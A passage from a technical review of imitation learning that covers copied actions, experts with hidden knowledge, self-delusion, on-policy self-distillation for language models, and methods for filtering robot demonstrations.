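This is only indirect evidence of copying. The planner proposes six paths and follows the one it rates most probable, regardless of the destination, so even a planner with a perfect model of traffic would often go somewhere else. When the researchers let it follow whichever path ended nearest the goal, it completed 31%. Adding reinforcement learning, which also trained the planner through practice and rewards, raised this to 50%. The car then almost never got stuck, but it collided in 22% of drives, up from 16%, and left the road in 27%, up from 9%.

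### Whether more data or a better loss would be enough

Spencer and colleagues object that none of this is really a causal problem. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the learner sees every variable that influences the expert. The expert therefore responds to a state in the same way whether someone set it up by hand or it occurred in a recording, so p(a | do(x)) equals p(a | x). With unlimited data covering every state, cloning would learn the right responses. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to too little data or a learner that can't represent the expert, made worse by the learner's own actions. They repeated experiments in which earlier papers, including de Haan and colleagues', had reported poor cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimization and other kinds of model.

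Every recording of a stop at a traffic light includes the moment when the light turns green and the driver starts. A learner that copies the driver's previous action gets that moment wrong, so one that reads the light perfectly would beat the copier's 95% accuracy. A learner will end up copying only if reading the light is too difficult for it, or if these moments are too rare to influence training.

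Spencer and colleagues therefore propose weighting each recorded example by how much more often its state occurs in the learner's driving than in the expert's. They estimate this ratio by letting the learner act in a simulator. Because the cloned driver spends most of its time stopped at green lights, the few recorded images of a stopped car at a green light would come to dominate training. The method needs no further input from the expert, but the recordings must already include the states in which the learner gets stuck. Their benchmarks could not show how much this helps in practice, because plain cloning already performed about as well as the expert on most of them.

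Collecting more demonstrations doesn't guarantee that they cover every state. Park and Levine wrote programs that move a simulated robot arm much as a person would, including occasional mistakes and recoveries, and trained learners on an unlimited stream of new demonstrations. Learners that also saw the previous 24 states predicted the demonstrations better than learners that saw only the current one, but could perform worse. Overfitting can't be the reason, because the learners never ran out of new examples. Park and Levine leave open whether the learners copied the last action or whether a longer input gives them more ways to end up in unfamiliar situations.

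In another of their experiments, all learners received the same information, but the inputs were scaled differently, for instance with positions multiplied by 10 or by 0.1. The learners made almost identical errors on the demonstrations, yet their success rates differed greatly. Even unlimited data of this kind did not determine how the learners would behave in the states they reached on their own.

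A better training objective doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot enter a seven-digit code on buttons whose positions changed with each attempt. The robot had to keep track of how many digits it had entered to know which came next, so the researchers added an objective that trained the network to predict that number. The network's predictions became more accurate on new expert demonstrations, but they were only 18% accurate on the robot's own attempts, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had apparently learned to use signs of progress that were reliable only when an expert was pressing the buttons.

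Training the robot to predict 50 future actions at a time instead of 10 helped, even when it carried out only 10 before looking again. A learner can guess the next action by copying the last one, but this works poorly for actions 50 steps later.

Long histories can hurt a policy even when it isn't copying past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) repeated the predictability test on diffusion policies, a newer type of robot policy that generates actions by gradually removing noise. Their actions depended less on past actions than the expert's did, which is the reverse of copying, but long histories still often made them worse. The paper's remedy was to have the network predict past actions as well as future ones, nearly the opposite of what Wen and colleagues did. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that this remedy helps only in some tasks.

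They blame poor coverage, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and expert demonstrations contain only a tiny part of them. In their method, a separate vision-language model picks out a few past images, such as the moment of each button press, and these are the only past images the policy sees. An attempt with several fumbled presses then looks much like a clean one. On four tasks with real robots, the success rate was 70% higher than with the best alternative. But someone has to specify which events matter in each task, just as Wen and colleagues had to know in advance that the previous action was the nuisance.

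## Copying an expert who knows more than the learner

A learner can't identify the true cause of an expert's action if its inputs don't include that cause. Suppose a driver hears on the radio that a bridge is closed and turns off the main road, while the camera films an ordinary junction. The radio report is hidden expert knowledge, meaning information the expert used but the learner can't see. On other days, the driver goes straight on at that junction. The learner can't tell the two kinds of day apart, and more recordings would only give it a better estimate of how often the driver turns off.

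### Four doors

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which this kind of imitation fails badly. In a four-door version, the first door gives a reward of 1 and opens with a code that never changes. The other three need no code. One gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2, and the winning door changes at random from game to game. The expert knows the winning door and opens it at once.

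In the recordings, the expert opens the second, third and fourth doors equally often, so the learner picks one of the three at random and earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, on average. A player who knew only the code would earn 1. With N doors, the learner's average is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), which approaches −2 as N grows. The learner predicts the expert as well as its observations allow, but no recording shows the code because the expert never needed it.

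A learner also won't learn to look for information that the expert already had. Suppose a note identified the winning door, and reading it reduced the reward by 0.1. A player who read it first would earn 1.9. The expert never reads the note, so the learner doesn't either. Later practice with rewards may not help with the original game, because the learner would have to stop guessing and then find the code by chance. Weihs and colleagues say this is practically impossible when the code is long.

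They also prove a general result. Write s for everything the expert knows and o for the part that the learner sees. If the learner can represent any policy based on o, cloning gives

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^*(a \mid s) \mid o\right]$$

The learner copies the expert's average behavior over all the situations that look the same to the learner. The cloning objective is highest when the learner's probabilities match how often the expert took each action in those situations, so a larger network or more data brings the learner closer to this average rather than to what the expert does in each one.

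*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves the same for language models and calculates the error that training can't remove. This error equals the information that the hidden knowledge carries about the expert's action, given what the learner sees. In the four-door game, the error is log 3, or about 1.1, because the learner can give the right door at most a third of its probability on average.

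The average of the expert's actions can also be a plainly bad strategy. In another example by Weihs and colleagues, a learner starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. The learner sees only a short distance, so copying the expert leads it to step left or right with equal probability until one end comes into view. If the ends come into view after 19 steps in either direction, this takes 361 steps on average, compared with 19 if the learner picked a direction and kept to it.

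### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

A learner that remembers its earlier steps might be expected to do better, since it could work out the hidden information from what happens. But the memory also contains the learner's own actions, and these can mislead it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog:

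1. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. Over many recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.
2. A model trained on the recordings predicts that the expert will open either box with probability 1/2, and that the opened box will contain the prize. Both predictions are right.
3. Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random.
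4. It treats this choice like any other action in its history. In the recordings, opening box 1 always meant that the prize was there, so it now predicts a prize with certainty.
5. The true probability is still 1/2.

An informed expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues use the term self-delusion for the learner's error of treating its own random choice as the same kind of evidence. The error matters more in longer tasks, where the learner could still choose differently later.

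In one example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best but is a little careless, playing it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The learner doesn't know which is best, so it starts by giving each machine a 20% chance. It tries machine 3 at random and wins nothing.

Write θ for the best machine, a for the action and o for the outcome. If an expert had played machine 3, Bayes' rule would give

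$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

For machine 3, the product is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03. For each of the other four, it is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The five products sum to 0.09, so the probability that machine 3 is best rises from 20% to 0.03/0.09, or 33%, after a loss.

The learner's choice did not depend on θ, so the factor P(a | θ) has no place in the calculation. Treating the action as an intervention removes it:

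$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The products are now 0.05 for machine 3 and 0.15 for each of the others, which gives 0.05/0.65, or about 8%. If the learner keeps playing machine 3 and keeps losing, the two calculations move further apart:

| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Probability that it is best, own actions as evidence | The same, own actions as interventions |
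|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated this game. Learners that treated their own actions as evidence settled on the wrong machine in two of three runs, while those that treated them as interventions found the best machine in all three.

Cloning teaches the learner to treat earlier actions as evidence of what the expert knew, because the expert took all of those actions in the training data. When the learner acts on its own, it treats its own actions the same way, an error called self-delusion. The result can look like the copycat problem, with the learner repeating itself endlessly. But Spencer and colleagues attributed the copycat problem to too little data or too weak a learner, whereas self-delusion would remain even with unlimited recordings and a perfect network.

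Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar game for 2,000 steps in many settings. In some of them, the cloned learner picked a machine at random and stayed with it, so it was right only a fifth of the time. A small change in the settings could decide whether it recovered. Cloning worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, and the formula suggests why. With the expert above, each loss doubles the odds of machine 3 against any other machine. Each loss would multiply those odds by 12 if the expert played the best machine 90% of the time, but would cut them by more than half if the expert played it only 25% of the time.

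### Sounding as sure as the expert

For a language model, the user's words are observations and its own words are actions. Ortega and colleagues point out that a model trained only to predict text treats both the same way. If it guesses that a meeting took place in March, it continues as though someone who knew the date had written "March". They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text reveals what the writer knew, and large when it doesn't.

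Averaging affects the first guess too. Suppose a biographer looks up the birth year of a little-known composer and writes "born in 1874". A model that knows only the rough period will spread its probability over several decades. When it generates text, it draws one year from that range and states it as plainly as the biographer did, so nothing in its output would show that it lacked the information. The biographer expressed no doubt because they had none, so imitating them teaches the model to assert facts it doesn't know. The model would also look things up or ask the user only as often as the people it imitates, even though it needs to more often.

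The opposite mismatch is usually less harmful. A model that knows more than the people it copies may ask questions it could answer itself. The gap can also be in skill rather than knowledge. Someone good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, and a model that copies them may not use one when it needs to.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested part of this argument on Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They measured how unfamiliar each trivia question was by asking the model 12 times before fine-tuning and counting the wrong answers. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that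 answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, spread across familiar and unfamiliar questions, and its behavior didn't depend on familiarity.

A multiple-choice test showed the averaging directly. In the training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The model learned the best blind guess for questions it couldn't answer, so on unfamiliar test questions it moved toward an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

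The comparison used short questions and an early model, but it was well controlled because only the labels on the training examples differed. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't require better experts, which is to find out what the model knows before fine-tuning and change the demonstrations that require knowledge it lacks.

### Teachers who have seen the solution

On-policy self-distillation, a newer training method, deliberately gives the expert extra information. The learner attempts a mathematics problem, and the expert, a copy of the same model that also has the reference solution, scores every token of the attempt. The learner then trains to match the expert's probabilities. The training states come from the learner's own attempts, so distribution shift should not be the problem.

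Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tried this on five open models that reason at length before answering. Accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell for all five. The largest fall was from 37.2% to 30.8%, or 17% in relative terms, and the smallest was less than one percentage point. They also trained the worst-affected model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a larger teacher, with and without the solution:

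| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Larger teacher without the solution | 39.2% |
| Larger teacher with the solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of itself with the solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped until it saw the solution. Giving teachers only the final answer did less harm than giving them the full derivation.

A teacher that is given the solution has little need to stop and check its work. In the examples Kaur and colleagues examined, such a teacher gave low probability to phrases like "but wait", even in an attempt that was heading for a wrong answer. Training with the informed larger teacher reduced the learner's use of "wait" per thousand tokens by about a third, while training with the uninformed teacher left it almost unchanged. This fits the four-doors example, where the learner copied the expert's directness without the knowledge that justified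 it. However, Kaur and colleagues say they haven't shown that losing such phrases causes the drop in accuracy.

With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as before or better. They fell behind only when they could reason for longer. Two models that answer without long reasoning improved slightly on an arithmetic game.

Hossain and colleagues tested where seeing the solution helps the teacher by cutting the learner's attempts short and having the model continue them with or without the solution. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, Qwen3-1.7B reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had ended correctly, the figures were 99% and 95%. The researchers therefore trained mostly on attempts with a correct final answer, and showed the teacher another of the learner's own attempts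 instead of the solution. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 to 3.8 percentage points at three model sizes. But this method gives up most of the guidance on failed attempts that DAgger was designed to provide.

Hossain and colleagues found that ordinary self-distillation also helped, by 3.05 points for the smallest model and 0.14 for the largest, whereas Kaur and colleagues found losses for models from the same family. The two groups used different training settings. For example, Hossain and colleagues capped how much any one token could count, which may have limited the damage. The teacher's advantage on failed attempts was smaller in the larger model they tested, so hidden information alone probably doesn't explain why the gain shrank with size.

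Two other papers varied who had the extra information. In *DOPD* (2026), giving it to only the teacher or only the learner produced small early gains followed by a decline. Giving it to both improved performance less than ordinary distillation without it. *DAPD* (2026) found that performance held up when both sides of the comparison had a full solution, and concludes that unequal information causes the decline, rather than the teacher's quality alone.

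### Remedies for guessing and for self-delusion

Asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches corrects self-delusion. When the learner plays machine 3 at random, an expert who knows that machine 1 is best still answers "machine 1". After enough such examples, the learner stops treating its own choices as evidence of which machine is best. Ortega and colleagues note that recordings alone can't provide these examples in general, because a recording can't show what would have followed a different choice.

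Expert answers don't solve the four-door problem, because an expert who knows the winning door will name it every time the learner asks and never mention the code or the note. The losses in self-distillation occurred even though the teacher scored the learner's own attempts.

Over a long task, a learner may be able to discover the hidden information. This is possible in the slot machine example because the best machine stays the same and every play gives a clue about which one it is. Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner trained on its own states can eventually match the expert's average performance if its history reveals the hidden information and early mistakes do no lasting harm. In their simulated control tasks, such learners made good use of history, while cloned learners did worse with it than without it. The proof does not apply to the four doors example, where the first choice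 ends the game and a mistake cannot be corrected.

The expert doesn't have to be available throughout. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) has the learner explore by itself and train a second model to infer the hidden variable from what happens. This model then fills in the hidden variable, first in the expert's recordings and later while the learner acts.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use only recordings of the expert. They separate what only the expert knows from disturbances that neither the expert nor the learner sees. When an airline sets fares, for instance, the experts know the season, but changing operating costs also affect the fares without their knowledge. If such disturbances die out after a while, older history can help separate them from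 the expert's intentions. Even then, the method is meant to learn the expert's average action given the history, so the learner still knows less than the expert after the noise is removed.

One can also limit what the expert passes on. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) trained a small language model to do household tasks in a text game. A stronger model, which knew where every object was, corrected its failed attempts. They wrote five versions of the stronger model's instructions, ranging from using almost none of this knowledge to using it freely. The cloned learner succeeded in 65.7% of games before any corrections. After one round of corrections, it succeeded in 73.1% when the stronger model was told to use the least knowledge, 91% with the middle version, and 5.2% when the stronger model could use its knowledge freely.

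If a phone was in desk 1, a good teacher explained that phones are often on desks, so it makes sense to search those before the drawers. The learner could apply this advice in a new house, whereas "The phone is in desk 1" would have helped only in that game. The teacher's hidden knowledge was therefore valuable as long as the teacher turned it into advice that someone without it could follow.

Weihs and colleagues let the training process determine when the learner should imitate the expert. An additional network tries to predict the expert's action from what the learner sees. The learner imitates the expert where this network succeeds and learns from rewards where it fails. This lets the learner ignore the expert at the four doors, but it requires a way to score attempts.

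### Two experts and one question

None of these methods identifies which answers are guesses. When a model assigns a probability of one third to each of three answers, it may lack the information to pick the right one, or all three may be acceptable. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) distinguish these cases in *Experts Don't Cheat* by collecting two independent expert answers to each question. They train the model to predict the first answer, then to predict the second given the first. The first answer improves the second prediction only if the model lacks information about how experts answer.

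One can check an answer y by dividing the learner's probability for y by its probability for y after it is shown that another expert answered y. At the four doors, the learner gives door 3 a probability of 1/3. If it is shown that another expert in the same game opened door 3, the probability rises to 1, so the ratio is 1/3. If experts chose at random among three equally good doors, the probability would stay at 1/3 and the ratio would be 1. For a well-calibrated learner, one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on how often it gives an answer that no expert would give. Here the limit is 2/3, which is exactly how often the learner picks a losing door.

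Johnson and colleagues tried this on a small grid with a frozen lake, part of which was unsafe. The experts always knew where the unsafe part was, but the model was given its location only half the time. When the model had the location, it took a safe shortcut across the ice. When it didn't, the check rejected every route across the lake, leaving only routes around it. The demonstration is small, and the method requires two experts with the same hidden information for every training example. It also can't supply behavior that the experts never showed, so at the four doors the learner could avoid guessing but still wouldn't have the code.

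### The best-informed expert

Someone choosing an expert to demonstrate the four-door task would naturally pick the one with the highest score. The table compares three experts, assuming the learner copies each one perfectly from what it can see and can read the note for the same 0.1 penalty.

| Expert | Expert's average | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the winning door | 2 | −0.67 |
| Doesn't know it, reads the note | 1.9 | 1.9 |
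| Doesn't know it, enters the code | 1 | 1 |

In the corridor, the expert with the highest score produces the worst learner. Weihs and colleagues found a similar pattern in a two-dimensional version, where learners did best with teachers whose view was closest to their own. Choosing a better-informed expert also hurts the learner in the slot machine example, because a more reliable expert makes self-delusion stronger.

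More knowledge doesn't always make an expert worse to learn from, as the household game shows. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) suggests ranking hidden information by how much it presupposes the solution, and treating information that presupposes more as riskier. By this standard, a teacher's general knowledge of where people keep phones carries little risk, while a worked solution carries a lot. An engineer who wrote a program may fix a bug in it without opening a file, so a recording of a newcomer searching for the cause may be more useful to the learner.

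Sometimes the learner has the expert's information when it acts, but the recordings omit it. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* shows that this can be just as harmful. Suppose a waiter remembers whether each customer likes tea or coffee, but the recordings show only that 70% of the cups contained coffee. A learner that can see each customer's preference could match this figure by serving everyone what they like. If it doesn't know what share of the recorded customers liked coffee, serving everyone the opposite could also match the figure. The learner could therefore adopt the worst possible policy, and it needs rewards, or a record of what the waiter knew, to tell the two policies apart.

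## Choosing better demonstrators and demonstrations

Although a better-informed expert can be harder to learn from, removing bad recordings sometimes raises a poorly performing clone's success rate by tens of percentage points. The size of the improvement depends on which recordings count as bad and how many remain.

### Four meanings of quality

People who call a demonstration good may mean any of four things:

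- A skilled person gave it.
- It reached the goal.
- The movement was smooth or quick.
- A learner does better when it trains on it.

The user ultimately cares only about the last of these, which is the hardest to measure. Leaving out each of 300 recordings in turn to test its effect would mean training and testing 300 more learners.

The four can conflict. An experienced driver can drive smoothly and still miss the right exit, while a novice who brakes at every junction may arrive. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) give a measured example in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*. They used 300 recordings of lay users steering a simulated robot arm to move a can, each labeled for skill from 1 (worse) to 3 (better). They chose which half of the recordings to remove in several different ways, and each time trained the same kind of learner on the rest.

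| How they chose the half to keep | Average skill label | Learner's success |
|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | about 2.0 | 31% |
| By skill label | 2.67 | 71% |
| By a spectral score for smoothness | 2.67 | 86% |
| By DemInf, a measure based on mutual information | 2.57 | 78% |
| By CUPID, an estimate of each recording's effect on the learner | 2.53 | 21% |

The half chosen by skill label and the half chosen by the spectral score had the same average label, but one produced a clearly better learner. DemInf and CUPID also kept recordings with similar labels, but their results differed by 57 points. CUPID is the only one of these methods designed to estimate usefulness to the learner directly, yet it did worse than no filter. It may do better when its developers run it, but this result shows that an estimate of usefulness can be badly wrong.

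### Known outcomes and known operators

If every recording has a score, such as the points in a game, one can rank the recordings and keep the top share. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, built a dataset where this should work perfectly. An experienced operator made two recordings from each of 100 starting positions. In one, the robot put a can in the right bin, and in the other it threw the can aside. A cloned learner with a memory of recent steps succeeded in 70% of attempts after training on all 200 recordings. It succeeded almost every time after training on 100 good recordings of the same task from another set. Three reinforcement learning methods given all 200 recordings and their success labels succeeded in only 6%, 45% and 75% of attempts, so deleting the failures would have worked better.

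The same study, known as robomimic, also compared operators. Six people used smartphones to control a simulated robot arm and recorded 50 demonstrations each. Two were experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). The table shows success rates for placing a square nut on a rod. Each figure is the best rate reached during training, averaged over three runs.

| Training recordings | Learner without memory | Learner with memory |
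|---|---|---|
| 100 worse | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 better | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 better, 100 worse | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 100 better, 100 okay | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| All 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 200 from one proficient operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Both learners did far better with 100 recordings from the better operators than with 100 from weaker ones. But compared with training on all 300 recordings, training on only the better operators' 100 raised the success rate of the learner without memory by 6 points, about as much as its results varied between runs, and lowered that of the learner with memory by 12. One explanation is that a learner with memory can identify from the last few movements whose style it is following, so it can use the weaker operators' data without mixing their habits into everything it does.

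### Why removing data can help

Cloning on recordings from several people produces a mixture of their policies. With enough data and a learner that can represent the mixture, the result is

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \sum_k w_k(s)\, \pi_k(a \mid s)$$

where π_k is the policy of person k and w_k(s) is the share of the recorded decisions in state s that person k made. Suppose a careful driver makes a mistake in 2% of decisions and a careless one in 10%. If each supplies half the decisions in every state, the clone makes mistakes in 6%, and more recordings of both only bring it closer to that figure. Removing the careless driver brings it down to 2%. The gain may matter more in a long task, where a noisy expert can raise the number of recordings needed exponentially.

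A careless demonstrator may also carry more weight than a careful one who gives the same number of demonstrations, because the cloning objective adds up over steps and careless demonstrations can take longer. In robomimic, the worse operators took 357 steps on average to place the nut, compared with 265 for the okay ones and 185 for the better ones. As a result, the worse third of the operators supplied 44% of the training examples and the better third only 23%.

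Even good demonstrations can be incompatible with each other. Suppose a tree stands in the middle of a track, and half the drivers steer 10 degrees left while the other half steer 10 degrees right. A learner that minimizes squared error averages the two, steers straight ahead and hits the tree. Removing either group's demonstrations fixes this. A learner that can assign probability to several distinct actions needs less filtering. When Mandlekar and colleagues made their learner predict a single action instead, its success rate on data from several operators fell considerably, with a relative drop of 58% on a two-arm task.

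### Learning quality from labels

Skill labels are rarely available for every recording. Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discern*, train a network to grade new recordings from a labeled set. The method, L2D, works as follows:

1. It cuts the labeled recordings into short segments and notes how far into the task each one comes, because the same movement can be sensible at the start and pointless at the end.
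2. It turns each segment into a short list of numbers. Training pushes apart segments from recordings of different quality, but keeps the final segments close together, because every successful attempt ends in much the same way.
3. A second network, the critic, gives each segment a score. It trains on pairs of segments, one from a better recording and one from a worse one, and learns to score the better one higher.
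4. For a new recording, the method counts the share of segments whose scores look like those of good recordings. It then keeps the recordings with the highest shares.

Kuhar and colleagues tested L2D on robomimic's nut task. They gave it labels for 150 recordings, and it chose 50 from another 150. When the same six people had made both sets, 43 of the 50 choices came from the better operators. A learner trained on these plus the 50 best labeled recordings succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. When different people had made the two sets, 39 of the 50 choices were good. A learner trained on those 50 alone succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice and 46% for a perfect one. On a real robot that stacked cubes, success rose from 50% to 80%, though with only ten trials.

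These gains are over a random selection of the same size, so they show that L2D recognizes good recordings, but not that discarding the others helped. With a perfect choice of 100 recordings, the robomimic learner with memory reached 66%, the same as Mandlekar and colleagues had found. They had reached 78% by keeping all 300. L2D also needed as many labels as there were recordings to sort, although one label could cover everything a person recorded.

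### Letting the learner's failures decide

Some demonstrations succeed but are hard to copy. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulated task in which scripts control two robot arms that insert a peg into a socket. Two of the three scripts sometimes block the overhead camera with the arms. The scripts still succeed, but a learner that depends on the camera may not. Choosing demonstrations by their outcome or by the demonstrator's skill would miss this problem.

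Their method, Demo-SCORE, finds such demonstrations by letting the learner try:

1. A learner trains on all the demonstrations, every one of which succeeded.
2. It attempts the task at several points during training, and someone or something records whether each attempt succeeded.
3. For each of these points except the last, a very small network trains to predict from a single state whether the attempt containing it succeeded.
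4. The method keeps the network that best predicts the outcomes of attempts from the last point. This guards against a network that has only memorized the quirks of one version of the learner.
5. The chosen network scores every state in each demonstration. If the average is below the network's average on the attempts it trained on, the method discards the demonstration.
6. A new learner trains on the rest.

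Demo-SCORE uses only the outcomes of the learner's attempts, whereas DAgger would require an expert to correct them. But with Demo-SCORE, the learner can't learn anything that isn't in the demonstrations.

On the nut task, Chen and colleagues mixed a skilled person's demonstrations with scripted ones that gripped the nut differently. Demo-SCORE discarded between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture, and average success rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. Adding the learner's own successful attempts to the full dataset instead gave 88.2%. With only ten attempts from each training point, Demo-SCORE still reached 92.0%, but 88.5% without the check in step 4.

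On four real-robot tasks, with 40 to 120 demonstrations each, success rose by almost 30 percentage points on average. The method tended to discard demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above or gripped a pen by the edge of its cap. A person reviewing the recordings might have seen no fault in either. The datasets suited the method, though, because Chen and colleagues had deliberately mixed distinct strategies in them. The method also needs a first learner that sometimes succeeds. In a harder task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the first learner never succeeded, so Chen and colleagues scored its attempts by the stages it completed. Success on the full task then rose from 0 to 20%.

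### Smoothness and speed

Running a half-trained robot takes time and can be dangerous, so several researchers have looked for signs of quality in the movement itself. *Learning from the Best* (2026) found that training on the smoother trajectories worked better than training on all of them. The spectral score of Sojib and colleagues, published a month later, breaks the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast oscillations, as one might break a sound into low and high notes. It then adds up their power. If x(t) is the position at step t of T, and X(Ω) is the strength of the oscillation at frequency Ω, the score is proportional to

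$$W = \sum_{\Omega} |X(\Omega)|^2$$

The method ranks recordings by W and discards those with the highest scores, on the reasoning that jerky corrections add power at high frequencies. Scoring a dataset takes about ten seconds, compared with five or six hours for DemInf or CUPID.

Sojib and colleagues removed half the recordings in eight experiments, which covered the can and nut tasks, two groups of operators, and learners given either exact positions or camera images. Average success rose from 58% to 74%. The average gain was about 30 points on the lay users' recordings and 3 points on the robomimic recordings. In another test, five older adults each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave with a real robot, which were used to fine-tune π0.5, a general-purpose robot model. Removing 40% of each person's recordings raised average success from 15% to 38%, and success improved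 for all five people.

It is less clear that smoothness explains these results. A standard identity, Parseval's theorem, gives

$$\sum_{\Omega} |X(\Omega)|^2 = T \sum_{t=1}^{T} |x(t)|^2$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the order of the positions, so shuffling a smooth path into a zigzag would leave W unchanged. But a recording that takes twice as long over the same path has about four times the score. Unless the researchers' program departs from this definition, the method therefore mostly removes slow recordings, along with those in which the hand is far from the origin of the coordinates. This could still work well, because slower operators in robomimic were also less skilled. Sojib and colleagues compared their score with path length and jerk, but not with duration. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026), an audit of published smoothness measures that controls for the length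 of recordings, concludes that smoothness ranks skill but not success.

### Keeping the good parts

A person who fumbles while picking up a mug may then close a drawer well. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) therefore discards subtasks instead of whole demonstrations. It first finds demonstrations that are consistent with the majority, which works only if good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. It then learns what each subtask normally looks like in those demonstrations and removes the subtasks across the dataset that differ most from this.

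The researchers tested this on a real robot that had to put a toy vegetable in a drawer and close it. They recorded 40 good demonstrations and 20 in which they imitated common mistakes. The robot completed the whole task in 15% of attempts after training on everything, 45% when an earlier method removed whole demonstrations, and 70% when the new method removed only subtasks. Training on just the 40 good demonstrations, as a perfect filter of whole demonstrations would do, also gave 15%. This suggests that the flawed demonstrations contained much useful behavior, but it doesn't explain why the earlier method did so much better than a perfect filter, so the exact figures deserve some caution. In four simulated tasks, the average was 73% when removing subtasks, 71% when removing whole demonstrations, and 65% when using everything. Demo-SCORE also worked about equally well in simulation whether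 it removed whole demonstrations or pieces of them.

One can also keep every step and give the better ones more weight. Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *SynIL*, argue that even a bad trajectory shows how the world responds to actions, and that discarding it loses this information. They start from the observation that skilled movement is usually coordinated, so a few joint patterns account for most of it. Their program measures how well a few patterns describe each short stretch of movement, with a small bonus for moving at all, since standing still would otherwise get a high score. It converts these scores into a reward for each step and then maximizes the sum of

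$$e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

over all recorded steps. Here Q(s, a) is the estimated total reward after action a in state s, and V(s) is an estimate of what usually follows from that state. With β = 0, every step counts equally and the method is plain cloning. With β = 3, the value used in the experiments, an action half a point better than usual has a weight of 4.5 and one half a point worse has a weight of 0.22. The same formula works with true rewards, so it also offers a way to use known returns without discarding anything.

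On the robomimic recordings, weighting raised success from 56.7% to 94.0% for the can and from 24.0% to 49.3% for the nut. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because Mandlekar and colleagues got 86.0% and 52.7% from the same recordings using plain cloning without memory. Tanaka and colleagues also warn that a repeated failure can be well coordinated, while a successful recovery may not be.

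Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, avoid grading demonstrations in advance. They assume that people aim for what they find acceptable rather than for the best possible result, so a novice may be content with a slow, jerky landing. The learner practices and tries to beat each demonstration on several costs, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. For each cost, the penalty is

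$$\max\{0,\; \alpha\,(f_{\text{learner}} - f_{\text{demonstration}}) + 1\}$$

where f is the cost and α sets the required margin. Once the learner's cost is lower by at least 1/α, the penalty is zero and that demonstration no longer affects training on that cost. Poor demonstrations drop out early, while the best continue to guide the learner. This goes beyond cloning, since it requires practice and a list of costs.

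### The price of a smaller dataset

A rough calculation shows when removing whole demonstrations pays. Let B be the loss from copying poor demonstrations and E the loss from having a limited number of recordings. Suppose a filter removes all the poor ones and keeps a share k of the dataset. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, the bound on E is inversely proportional to the number of recordings, so E becomes E/k. The filter reduces the total loss only if

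$$B > E\left(\frac{1}{k} - 1\right)$$

A filter that keeps half the recordings helps only if B is larger than E, and one that keeps a third helps only if B is more than twice E. More recordings reduce E but not B, so strict filters suit large datasets better. They may also suit a learner such as π0.5, which already has general skills from earlier training and probably needs fewer examples of a new task.

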